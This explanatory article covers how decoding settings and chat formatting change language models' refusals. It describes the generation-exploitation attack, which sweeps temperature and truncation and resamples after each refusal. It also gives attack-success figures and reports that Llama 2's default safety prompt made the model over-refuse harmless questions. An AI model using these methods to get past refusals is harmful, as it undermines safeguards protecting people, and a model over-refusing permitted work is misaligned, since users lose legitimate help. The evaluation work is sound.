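# How sampling and decoding settings change the safety behavior of language models

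## How does a model choose its words, and which settings control the choice?

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. Separate software picks one fragment, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Developers of public chat models usually give them safety training, which shifts the probabilities so that the model refuses requests for help with things like fraud or weapons. The rules for picking a fragment are part of the separate software, and whoever runs the model can often change them with a line of configuration. The same model may therefore refuse the same question less often under one set of rules than under another.

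Engineers call the process of choosing words "decoding". *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bridge between a next-token predictor and a text generator. A decoding configuration is the full set of choices that turn a model's probabilities into text: temperature, truncation, seed, system prompt and chat template.

### From scores to probabilities

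Models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is a fixed list, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step the model computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token on the list. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

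p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Lowering T widens the gaps between the scores, which concentrates probability on the most likely token. Raising T flattens the distribution.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, gives the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature T = 1, their probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. At T = 2, the top token drops to 45.3% and the bottom one rises to 7.9%, about four times its share at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the bottom token has 0.1%. The ranking is the same at all three temperatures.

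An exponential is always above zero, so the softmax leaves every token in the vocabulary with some probability, however small, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out. (Why harmful answers keep more than a trace of it is a question about training.)

### Greedy decoding, sampling and truncation

The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Most software exposes it as temperature 0. The temperature formula would divide by zero at that setting, so implementations treat 0 as a special case.

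A model can instead sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. One way is to lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draw a pseudo-random number in that range, and take the token whose stretch contains it. A seed is the value that starts the random number generator. The same seed, model, input and hardware behavior produce the same answer.

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet answers at temperature 0 can differ between runs. Hydari and Iqbal, drawing on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, trace much of this to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. This can cause tiny rounding differences, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful requests, five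 times each at temperature 0. Depending on the model, 5 to 12% of the requests received different labels from one run to the next. Some of this variation came from inconsistent labeling of the answers, so these figures are upper bounds on the variation in the models' behavior.

Plain sampling has a known weakness. Tens of thousands of tokens are each very unlikely, but together they hold enough probability that a long text will sooner or later include one that makes no sense. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) blamed this "unreliable tail" for much incoherent output. Truncation rules set the tail to zero and rescale what is left before the draw:

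- Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens, however the probability falls among them.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling and introduced in the 2019 paper, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The set shrinks when one token dominates and grows when the distribution is flat.
- Min-p, from *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), keeps every token that has at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. At min-p = 0.1, a top token at 80% puts the cutoff at 8%, and a top token at 20% puts it at 2%.

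Many programs apply several of these settings at once. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, defaults to top-k 40, top-p 0.95, min-p 0.05, temperature 0.8 and a random seed, according to Debian's *llama-server* manual page.

### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose a model receives a harmful request and its first token can only be "refuse", with probability 99%, or "comply", with probability 1%, at temperature T = 1. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) states that dividing the logits by T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

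At T = 2, the power is one half. The square roots of 0.99 and 0.01 are about 0.995 and 0.1, so the probability of "comply" is 0.1 / 1.095, or about 9.1%. At T = 0.5, the power is two. The squares are 0.9801 and 0.0001, so the probability of "comply" is about 0.01%. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 therefore makes the harmful branch roughly 900 times as likely, without changing the model.

With top-p = 0.95 added at T = 1, "refuse" alone covers 99%, which already exceeds 95%, so top-p removes "comply" and the model always refuses. At T = 2, "refuse" covers only 90.9%, so top-p also keeps "comply", which has the other 9.1%. This assumes that the software applies temperature before truncation. If it truncates first, top-p uses the T = 1 probabilities and removes "comply" whatever the temperature setting.

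| T | "refuse" | "comply" | top-p 0.95, temperature first | top-p 0.95, temperature last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 0.01% | removes "comply" | removes "comply" |
| 1 | 99% | 1% | removes "comply" | removes "comply" |
| 1.5 | 95.5% | 4.5% | removes "comply" | removes "comply" |
| 2 | 90.9% | 9.1% | keeps "comply" | removes "comply" |

The probability columns show the distribution before truncation. With temperature applied first, the switch happens at about T = 1.56. Min-p at 0.05 behaves similarly here and readmits "comply" at about T = 1.53. Top-k at 40 keeps both tokens at every temperature. Applying temperature before or after top-k makes no difference, because temperature never changes the ranking.

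Inference engines, the programs that run models, differ in when they apply temperature. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* that Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang apply it first by default, while llama.cpp applies it last. So "temperature 2, top-p 0.95" describes two different distributions, depending on the engine.

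Below T = 1 the effect reverses, so temperature-last is not the safer order in general. For example, suppose a weaker refusal gives "refuse" 94% and "comply" 6%, and T = 0.7. If temperature is applied first, "refuse" rises to about 98%, and top-p then removes "comply". If temperature is applied last, top-p acts on the original 94% and keeps both tokens, and "comply" ends up with about 1.9%.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that the order of the truncation rules also matters, because each rule may recompute its sums after the previous one has rescaled the probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities of 50, 30, 10 and 10%, applying top-p = 0.6 and then top-k = 2 leaves two tokens. If top-k comes first, it rescales the top two to 62.5 and 37.5%, and top-p then keeps only one.

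How much the order matters in practice depends on the temperature. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) reversed the order for top-p and min-p on seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and accuracy changed by at most 4 points at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. But the tests used math and multiple-choice questions, and average accuracy on those would barely reflect a change in the frequency of something that happens 1% of the time.

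A real vocabulary holds far more than two tokens, which matters most at high temperature. Roush and colleagues counted how many tokens each rule keeps when temperature is applied first. For top-p at 0.9, the median rose from 2 tokens at T = 1 to about 90,000 at T = 2. For min-p at 0.1, it rose from 1 to 14. Most of the extra tokens are junk. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3.5-9B resolved 0 of 100 software issues at T = 2 under top-p, because its commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. It resolved 51 under top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest and so keeps the same set at every temperature.

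A high temperature can therefore make a model produce nonsense instead of refusing or complying. The unlikely tokens in the tail would take some of the probability that "refuse" loses, so the 9.1% in the example is probably too high for a real model with the same 99-to-1 split between its two leading tokens. The example also assumes that the first token decides the whole answer. A real model reads each chosen token before it picks the next, so an early token influences the rest of the answer but doesn't strictly determine it.

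### The system prompt and the chat template

The system prompt and the chat template change the text from which the model computes its logits. Temperature and truncation then act on those logits.

A system prompt is a block of instructions, usually at the start of a conversation, in which the operator of a service tells the model how to behave. A chat template formats a list of messages as a single sequence of tokens, often with special marker tokens that show where each message begins and whether it comes from the system, the user or the assistant. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide explains that a chat model still works by continuing a sequence of tokens, and that the markers give it the structure of the conversation. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they share a base model. The guide says that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse,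 but it gives no figures. Many templates also end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

A different system prompt or template can change the example's 99% itself. If it fell to 90%, top-p = 0.95 would keep "comply" even at T = 1, whether temperature or top-p is applied first.

### Safety training, refusals and judges

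Safety training usually has two stages. In the first, supervised stage, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, which makes similar refusals more likely. In the second, people or another model compare or score the model's answers, and preference training or reinforcement learning makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. Larsen notes that these methods may not explicitly encourage consistent behavior across sampling settings.

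Chat training as a whole makes a model less sensitive to its decoding settings. Shi and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version and measured entropy, which is low when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens. On math problems, entropy was 1.05 for the base model and 0.27 for the chat model. On news text, it was 2.37 and 0.52. The chat model's scores also varied less between decoding methods on most tasks. None of these tasks tested refusals, and for a harmful request, the small probability left on other tokens is what matters.

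Measuring that remainder requires a judge, which is a classifier, model or person that labels each answer. A refusal is an answer that the stated judge labels as declining the request. Larsen used language models as judges with three labels: refuse, partial (some information, with caveats) and comply. Two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed on 89.1% of the answers they both labeled, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.62. The judges agreed fairly well but were far from interchangeable. Across 20 configurations, the label for Llama 3.1 8B's answer changed at least once on 32% of requests under one judge and on 27.3% of the same requests under the other.

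Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which a tester obtains a harmful answer, and ASR@N allows N attempts per request. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% can greatly overstate ASR, because it counts partial answers and useless garbled text produced at high temperature as harmful. In Larsen's test, the Llama judge labeled 83.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers as refusals, 10.9% as partial and 5.9% as compliance, so counting partial answers as harmful would nearly triple the harmful share.

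### Ordinary changes and deliberate ones

Settings can matter to safety because operators change them in ordinary deployments, for variety or cost, without thinking about refusals. A writing tool's developer might raise the temperature for livelier prose, or a company might trim a long system prompt to pay for fewer tokens. La Rosa found that the usual default temperatures lie between 0.6 and 1.0. The configuration file of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sets 0.6, llama.cpp sets 0.8, and the OpenAI and Anthropic API references give 1.0. Without truncation, "comply" in the two-token example has a chance of about 0.05% at 0.6 and 1% at 1.0. Over a million such requests, that is roughly 470 harmful openings at 0.6 and 10,000 at 1.0, though both temperatures are normal defaults. Operators therefore need to know the rate at the settings they actually use.

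An adversary can deliberately try many configurations, keep whichever works best for a given request, and sample again after every refusal. Huang and colleagues named this the generation-exploitation attack in 2023. The rate at the default settings is a poor measure of this risk, and the relevant figure is the worst case across all the settings and repeated samples available to the attacker. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model controls every decoding setting, while an API customer controls only those the provider exposes.

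## How much do temperature, top-p and top-k change what a model refuses?

In 2023 Huang and colleagues claimed that their generation-exploitation attack could undo the safety training of open-weight chat models by changing only the decoding settings. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as showing that such changes substantially raise the rate of harmful answers. Later studies mostly find that sampling makes refusals less consistent, but their estimates of the effect's size differ widely. Much of the difference comes from how each study counts a failure.

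### Repeating the 2023 experiments

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) repeats Huang and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 models, using 100 requests from MaliciousInstruct. The chance that a single answer was harmful changed little across decoding configurations for the 13-billion-parameter chat model, but rose more clearly with temperature for the 7-billion-parameter one. At higher temperatures, more requests also had more than a negligible chance of getting a harmful answer. Counting a request as broken if any of many repeated answers was harmful therefore gave very high success rates, even where the single-answer rate had barely changed.

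Generating more answers per request can greatly raise the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer, even if the sampling settings have no effect. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates 49 answers per request under various settings of temperature, top-p and top-k. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of being harmful, whatever the settings, about 63% of requests would get at least one harmful answer. The gap between that 63% and the 2% for a single default answer would come entirely from the 48 extra attempts.

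Chen, Zhang and colleagues also show an example in which lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 bypassed Llama 2 7B Chat's safety training. This is surprising, because if the model normally refuses the request, a lower temperature would be expected to make refusal more likely. The example has only one answer at each setting, so the difference could easily be luck.

Full replications on newer models are scarce. Most later studies vary only the temperature, and their results depend on the model and the attack:

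- *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) reports that a higher temperature alone raised attack success, in line with Huang and colleagues. Random edits to the request on top of sampling usually lowered it again.
- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares temperatures 0 and 0.7. Average harmfulness was always higher at 0.7 for models based on Llama, with no discernible effect for those based on Mistral.
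- *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports that ASR rose with temperature for most models, but Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B hardly moved, from 53.3 to 53.9%.
- In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), ASR under an attack called LAA went from 2% at T = 0 to 20% at T = 1.

Such figures are hard to compare across papers because most jailbreak papers neither fix nor report the temperature, according to *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026).

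### Temperatures between 0 and 1

Larsen's test at temperature 0 was part of a larger study of the temperature range that most deployments use. The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The 876 requests came from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench and had no jailbreak wording. Larsen ran every request at temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 with five seeds each, which gave 20 answers per request from each model and 70,080 in total. Larsen turned off top-p and top-k and used no system prompt, so only temperature and seed varied within each model. The absence of a system prompt can also affect refusals.

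The table gives the flip rate, which is the share of requests whose label changed at least once between refuse, partial and comply. Claude 3.5 Haiku assigned the labels.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
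| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1.0. For all four models, the largest increase was between greedy decoding (T = 0) and T = 0.3, so even a low temperature loses much of the consistency of greedy decoding. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate hardly changed above T = 0.3. The rates in the last column are higher partly because 20 answers have more chances to disagree than five.

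A flip can come from just one differing answer, so Larsen also measured how large the majority was. On average, 97.7% of a request's five answers shared the most common label at T = 0, and 94.2% did at T = 1.0. This decline is statistically clear but small. Most requests got the same label every time.

Requests about copyrighted material made up a large part of that minority. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By that standard, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, against 22% of 118 hacking requests and none of 15 self-harm requests. Copyright requests also had the highest compliance rate of any category, at 45.9%. Larsen suggests that this reflects model uncertainty about whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. Much of the measured instability therefore concerns song lyrics and book passages, which most people would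 consider less serious than weapons.

The category figures are approximate, since Larsen assigned the categories afterwards by keyword. They imply about 132 unstable requests across copyright, hacking and misinformation (20% of 30 requests), which is more than Larsen reports for the whole set on any of the four models. This might be because some requests matched the keywords of two categories.

### How much of the flipping comes from the judge

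Answers can disagree in more ways with three labels than with two. When Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, the average flip rate over all 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Counting them as refusals instead lowered it to 11.4%. More than half of the original flips were therefore only between refusals and partial answers.

Larsen also recalculated the flip rate using only the answers on which both judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, agreed. For the two models whose answers both judges had labeled, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Keeping only these answers removes some judge errors but also removes genuinely borderline answers, so the drop doesn't measure judge error alone.

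Identical answers give a cleaner test of the judge's inconsistency. At T = 0, Llama 3.1 8B produced the same text under all five seeds for 643 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to one of them. Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to nine, or 5.8%. If that rate held for all 876 requests, the judge alone would produce about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0. The rate may not hold, and nine cases are too few to extrapolate from reliably, but the greedy column of the table above is probably too high for this model. The Claude judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which likely added to the noise.

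### How many answers a reliable label takes

Most safety benchmarks take one answer per request. To see how often that gives the wrong label, Larsen used the majority label over all of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to each request as the reference and compared it with labels from smaller samples of the same answers. Llama 3.1 70B judged the answers in this analysis.

| Answers drawn | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All temperatures pooled |
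| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 100% by construction | 100% by construction | 100% by construction | 100% by construction | 96.3% |
| 10 | – | – | – | – | 97.8% |

One answer is enough for more than 97% agreement at temperature 0, and three are enough at 0.3. Three are not enough at 0.7 and 1.0, where Larsen recommends using all five. A test that mixes temperatures needs ten answers.

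These numbers overstate how reliable small samples are, because the reference at each temperature comes from only five answers and the smaller samples come from those same five. A fresh set of answers might have a different majority, especially at T = 1.0, so the five-answer recommendation at high temperature is better read as a minimum.

A majority label also doesn't show how often a model responds differently. If a model refuses a request 16 times out of 20, "refuse" is the correct majority label, but a user who asks several times will probably still get a response other than a refusal. Larsen found at least one compliant answer for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, or 13%. In half of those cases, a user should expect to need at most two tries to get one. So most of this 13% are requests that the models answer fairly often, and single-answer tests would catch many of them.

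### Why compliance was lowest where stability was worst

The models Larsen tested were least consistent at T = 1.0, but they also complied least often at that temperature, in 3.0% of answers. That is about half the average compliance rate across all temperatures, which the label counts imply was about 6%.

These results are consistent because stability and compliance measure different things. Raising the temperature moves probability away from the most likely answer, and for some harmful requests that answer is to comply. If a model complies with a request 90% of the time at T = 1, greedy decoding complies every time, so sampling at T = 1 lowers compliance by 10 points and makes the label less stable. If the model instead refuses a request 99% of the time at T = 1, sampling raises compliance from 0% to 1%. The average effect over a test set depends on its mix of such requests.

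Another explanation, which Larsen offers but didn't test, is that high-temperature answers are less coherent and so fail to engage with the request. The judge had no label for garbled text, so it had to give such answers one of the three it had. Howard and colleagues counted garbled answers separately. On harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 7B refuses under greedy decoding, they found that only about 0.1% of its answers at T = 1.0 were garbled. But they used top-p and top-k, which remove the unlikely tokens that Larsen left in, so Larsen's explanation is still plausible for untruncated sampling. A fourth label for incoherent answers would settle the question.

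### Temperatures up to 2

Howard and colleagues measured how often a model that refuses a request under greedy decoding still refuses it when sampled. They ran seven open-weight models on 2,650 requests from three public datasets (JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak), drawing ten answers per request at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. About half of the requests were harmless. Three judge models voted on each answer, and a separate detector flagged garbled text, which counted as neither a continued refusal nor a coherent non-refusal.

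On average, the models kept 96.8% of their greedy refusals at T = 1.0, 95.1% at T = 1.5 and 91.9% at T = 2.0. More than half of the loss at T = 2.0 therefore appears above T = 1.0, outside the usual range of defaults. The table's "kept" columns are averages over the three datasets. The other columns give the share of greedily refused requests for which at least one of the ten answers was a coherent non-refusal.

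| Model | Kept, T = 1.0 | Kept, T = 2.0 | Any of ten, T = 1.0 | Any of ten, T = 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 91.5% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.4% | 93.3% | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.9% | 86.7% | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 97.6% | 94.6% | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 95.2% | 88.3% | 16.9% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98.4% | 96.5% | 6.8% | 14.5% |
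| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% | 92.2% | 3.2% | 15.6% |

The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, lost the most refusals at T = 2.0, so being larger did not prevent losses among these models. Garbled text replaced some of its refusals and made up as much as 7.2% of its answers on one group of requests.

As in Larsen's study, the risk was uneven across requests. When Qwen2.5-7B answered harmful requests at T = 2.0 that it had refused under greedy decoding, 6.2% of its answers were coherent non-refusals. If every request had the same chance, about 47% would get at least one coherent non-refusal in ten answers. The measured figure was 25.1% of all the requests it had refused under greedy decoding, so a smaller group of requests must have gotten coherent non-refusals repeatedly.

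The Llama row looks far better at T = 1.0 than Larsen's 23.6% flip rate for the same model. Several differences between the studies would lead to a better result. Howard and colleagues tested only requests that the model refuses under greedy decoding, while Larsen's figure includes borderline requests that got mixed answers from the start. Howard and colleagues also used two labels instead of three, and their truncation rule cut off unlikely tokens. Different test requests and judges will also have contributed.

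The panel's labels seem fairly reliable. Three of the researchers labeled 50 answers by hand, and the panel matched their majority on 45. On the other five, the panel labeled the answer a refusal and the human majority didn't. If that pattern holds, the real number of non-refusals is somewhat higher than the table shows.

Temperature also changes how a model words its refusals. Qwen2.5-7B began 72.5% of its answers to harmful requests with a stock opening, such as an apology, at T = 1.0, and 47.3% at T = 2.0. Most of the drop came from the model refusing in other ways, such as gently redirecting the user or advising against the plan. A test that recognizes only stock openings would therefore count more than half of the answers at T = 2.0 as non-refusals, although the panel found coherent non-refusals in 6.2% of them.

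Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding to preserve refusals during sampling. The software first generates the opening of an answer greedily. If the opening matches known refusal wording, the software finishes and returns that refusal. Otherwise, it discards the opening and samples normally at the chosen temperature. At T = 2.0, this raised the share of refusals kept from 91.9% to 98.3%, and it increased the median response time by 2.2 to 4.3% for requests the model doesn't refuse. The method can't help with harmful requests that the model already answers under greedy decoding, and it also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless ones.

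### Top-p and top-k on their own

Few published measurements isolate the effect of top-p or top-k on refusals. Larsen switched both off. Howard and colleagues gave each model one fixed truncation scheme, so their comparison between models also reflects differences in truncation. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses top-k 40 and top-p 0.9 in all its Llama 2 and Vicuna tests, at temperature 0.8, the default in the program Ollama. The replication in *Comparison requires valid measurement* comes closest to a direct test, and it found that single-answer success on the larger Llama 2 chat model stayed roughly level across configurations.

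In theory, truncation works like a lower temperature and pushes each request toward its most likely answer. In the earlier two-token example, that answer was refusal. But if "comply" has a probability of 60% and "refuse" 40%, top-p at 0.5 removes the refusal and the model complies every time. Tighter truncation should therefore make labels more stable without necessarily making the model safer. No one has measured how these effects balance on a realistic set of requests for recent models.

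At high temperature, the truncation rule also determines whether the answer makes sense. Howard and colleagues first tried Llama-3.1-8B at its default setting, top-p of 0.9. Their detector flagged 70.5% of answers as garbled at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2.0. When they switched the model to p-less sampling, a newer rule that adapts its cutoff to the shape of the distribution, its answers stayed coherent.

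Under ordinary top-p, a very high temperature ruins both Llama's harmful answers and its harmless ones. Newer truncation rules keep both kinds of answer usable at that temperature, so better text quality can also make the setting useful to an attacker. Safety results obtained with one truncation rule at T = 2.0 may therefore be a poor guide to results with another.

### Quantization and temperature together

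Operators often compress a model before they deploy it. Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, but introduces small rounding errors. These errors shift the logits slightly, so they could add to the effects of temperature.

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models from six families at three levels of precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. They collected about 322,000 answers from 161 configurations and used a group of six models to judge them. Compression to 4 bits did not raise the attack success rate for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, initially the weakest model, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

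Temperature did more harm, mainly by making models' decisions less stable. Prasad and Pal's measure of changing decisions reached 53.0% at T = 1.0 for vulnerable models, even where average ASR changed only modestly. The two changes did not systematically compound. On an index where zero means that their effects add up, the results ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so their combined damage was usually close to the sum of their separate effects, or less.

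Their conclusion that standard quantization is reasonable for strongly aligned models holds on average, but individual compressed copies can be exceptions. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small models with compressed copies under greedy decoding. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak requests at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious without becoming better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant answer. The 4-bit copy continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.

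Kaya then added random errors of the same size to the weights. These errors shifted the models in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero, so the shift depends on the particular rounding errors in each copy. Kaya also describes larger changes in an audit, Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026). The refusal rates of some compressed copies changed by up to 57 points, but no copy made with Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, changed by more than 3 points.

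Kaya's 8-bit copies are a useful comparison for flip rates. In the test with supplied first words, they changed the label on 3.0 to 10.1% of requests, depending on the model, with no significant change in the overall rate. A tiny disturbance can flip many labels in both directions without changing the average, and sampling does the same on a larger scale.

### Why the refusals can collapse while the average barely moves

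Both findings can be true of the same model, as the results side by side suggest:

| Study | Models | Average over answers | Several answers per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Comparison requires valid measurement* | Llama 2 13B Chat | success changes little across settings | very high success if any answer counts |
| Larsen | four, 7–12B | compliance lowest at T = 1.0 (3.0%) | 13% of request–model pairs had a compliant answer among 20 |
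| Howard and colleagues | seven, up to 27B | refusal of harmful requests 87.7% greedy, 84.8% at T = 2.0 | 14.5–38.2% of greedy refusals broke in ten answers at T = 2.0 |
| Prasad and Pal | nine | ASR can change only modestly | up to 53.0% on their instability measure at T = 1.0 |

The averages for Howard and colleagues are calculated from their results for each model and dataset, with garbled answers counted as failures to refuse. Average refusal of harmful requests fell by only 3 percentage points between greedy decoding and T = 2.0, partly because sampling also turns some compliant answers into refusals. On XSTest, Gemma-4-E2B refused 83.5% of harmful requests under greedy decoding and 85.1% at T = 2.0, even though it no longer refused some of the requests it had refused under greedy decoding. These changes can cancel out in an average, but the number of requests that a model has failed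 to refuse at least once cannot fall as more answers are sampled.

The average is a suitable measure for an operator whose users ask once, but Huang and colleagues were concerned with users who can retry. The evidence supports a weaker version of their claim, that for many open-weight models some combination of settings and attempts will get past a substantial share of refusals. For most models at ordinary temperatures, there is only weak evidence for the stronger claim that changing the temperature makes a typical answer much more harmful.

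A result for one model is also little help in predicting another's. Even similar models can differ greatly, as Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-E4B show. The direct replication used Llama 2, which is several generations old. The newer studies cover small and medium-sized open-weight models, and none of the four studies in the table tested the largest commercial systems.

Garbled text can make the loss of safety look larger than it is. If every response other than a refusal counted as a successful attack, Llama-3.1-8B would appear almost completely unsafe at T = 2.0 with its default top-p. Counting gibberish as refusal would instead understate how often the readable answers are unsafe.

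Even a coherent non-refusal may be harmless, because the answer may be vague or wrong, or the request may be a harmless one that the model should never have refused. Of the 1,107 requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding in Howard and colleagues' study, 1,019 were harmful by the datasets' labels. The 14.5 to 38.2% in the table counts broken refusals, and the share of requests that yielded real help with something harmful is smaller by an unknown amount. Howard and colleagues also checked requests that the models answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, and at T = 2.0 only 0.7 to 1.4% of the sampled answers to these were harmful.

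## What happens when the system prompt or chat template is missing?

Developers usually train models for safety on conversations in one chat template. The model sees a harmful request between particular markers and learns to refuse after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. But someone who runs an open-weight model can send the request without a template, use another model's template or drop the system prompt, and the model will still generate text. The text around a request is therefore part of the decoding configuration, even though it isn't a sampling setting.

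Removing the system prompt or chat template could weaken refusals for two reasons. The model may have learned to refuse mainly in text that looks like its training conversations, or the missing text may have told it to refuse requests that it wasn't trained to refuse. A chat template contains markers and usually no instructions, so removing it mostly tests the first explanation. Removing a system prompt can weaken refusals for either reason.

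### Llama 2's default safety prompt

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with sample code that added a safety prompt by default. The prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible while staying safe. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta used this prompt in every chat model evaluation in its technical report.

In August 2023 Meta recommended removing Llama 2's system prompt as the default, but kept it in the code as an optional example. Users had reported that the model refused harmless questions, and Meta cited the prompt's overly broad instructions to be cautious as an example of the cause. So within weeks of the release, Meta's published safety results described a configuration that it no longer recommended. Meta did tell developers in its paper, *Llama 2* (2023), to run safety tests tailored to their applications before deployment.

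Lyu and colleagues measured the prompt's effect on Llama 2 7B Chat and also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used AdvBench and DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct requests from four categories that fine-tuned models often answer. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | System prompt | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, DirectHarm4 | Math accuracy |
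| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | none | 0.2% | 2.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 safety prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | none | 1.9% | 27.3% | 71.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 safety prompt | 0.0% | 0.8% | 69.5% |

(Other tables in the same paper give 0.75% instead of 0.0% for Llama 2 with the prompt on DirectHarm4, a difference of three requests.)

Llama 2 refused almost all plain harmful requests even without the default system prompt, so adding the prompt gave little extra protection against them and made the model much less useful for ordinary tasks. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, also fell from 56.6% to 34.6% with the prompt. Accuracy alone can't show how much of this drop came from wrong refusals and how much from answers in the wrong form. With GPT-3.5, by contrast, the same prompt cut the number of DirectHarm4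 requests that got harmful answers from 109 to 3, while its math score fell by less than two points. Most of this safety gain would not have appeared on AdvBench, because GPT-3.5 already refused about 98% of those requests without a system prompt.

In 2023 Meta removed a system prompt to reduce false refusals. *Suggested System Prompt*, a third-party copy of its later guidance for Llama 4, recommends adding one for the same purpose. Refusals evidently depend on what the prompt tells the model to do, so "with a system prompt" is too vague a description of a test.

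Defaults can also change without the operator noticing. Meta's format page for Llama 3.1 shows an example system message that contains a knowledge cutoff, the current date and a sentence calling the model a helpful assistant, but no safety text. On Hugging Face's forum, the user yuchenlin reported in *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default* that an updated template had started inserting a system message with these dates. Another user complained that the hidden prefix was causing "massive headaches". An operator who leaves the system prompt empty may still be sending one, and if it contains the current date, the input changes every day.

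### Recent models and the system prompt

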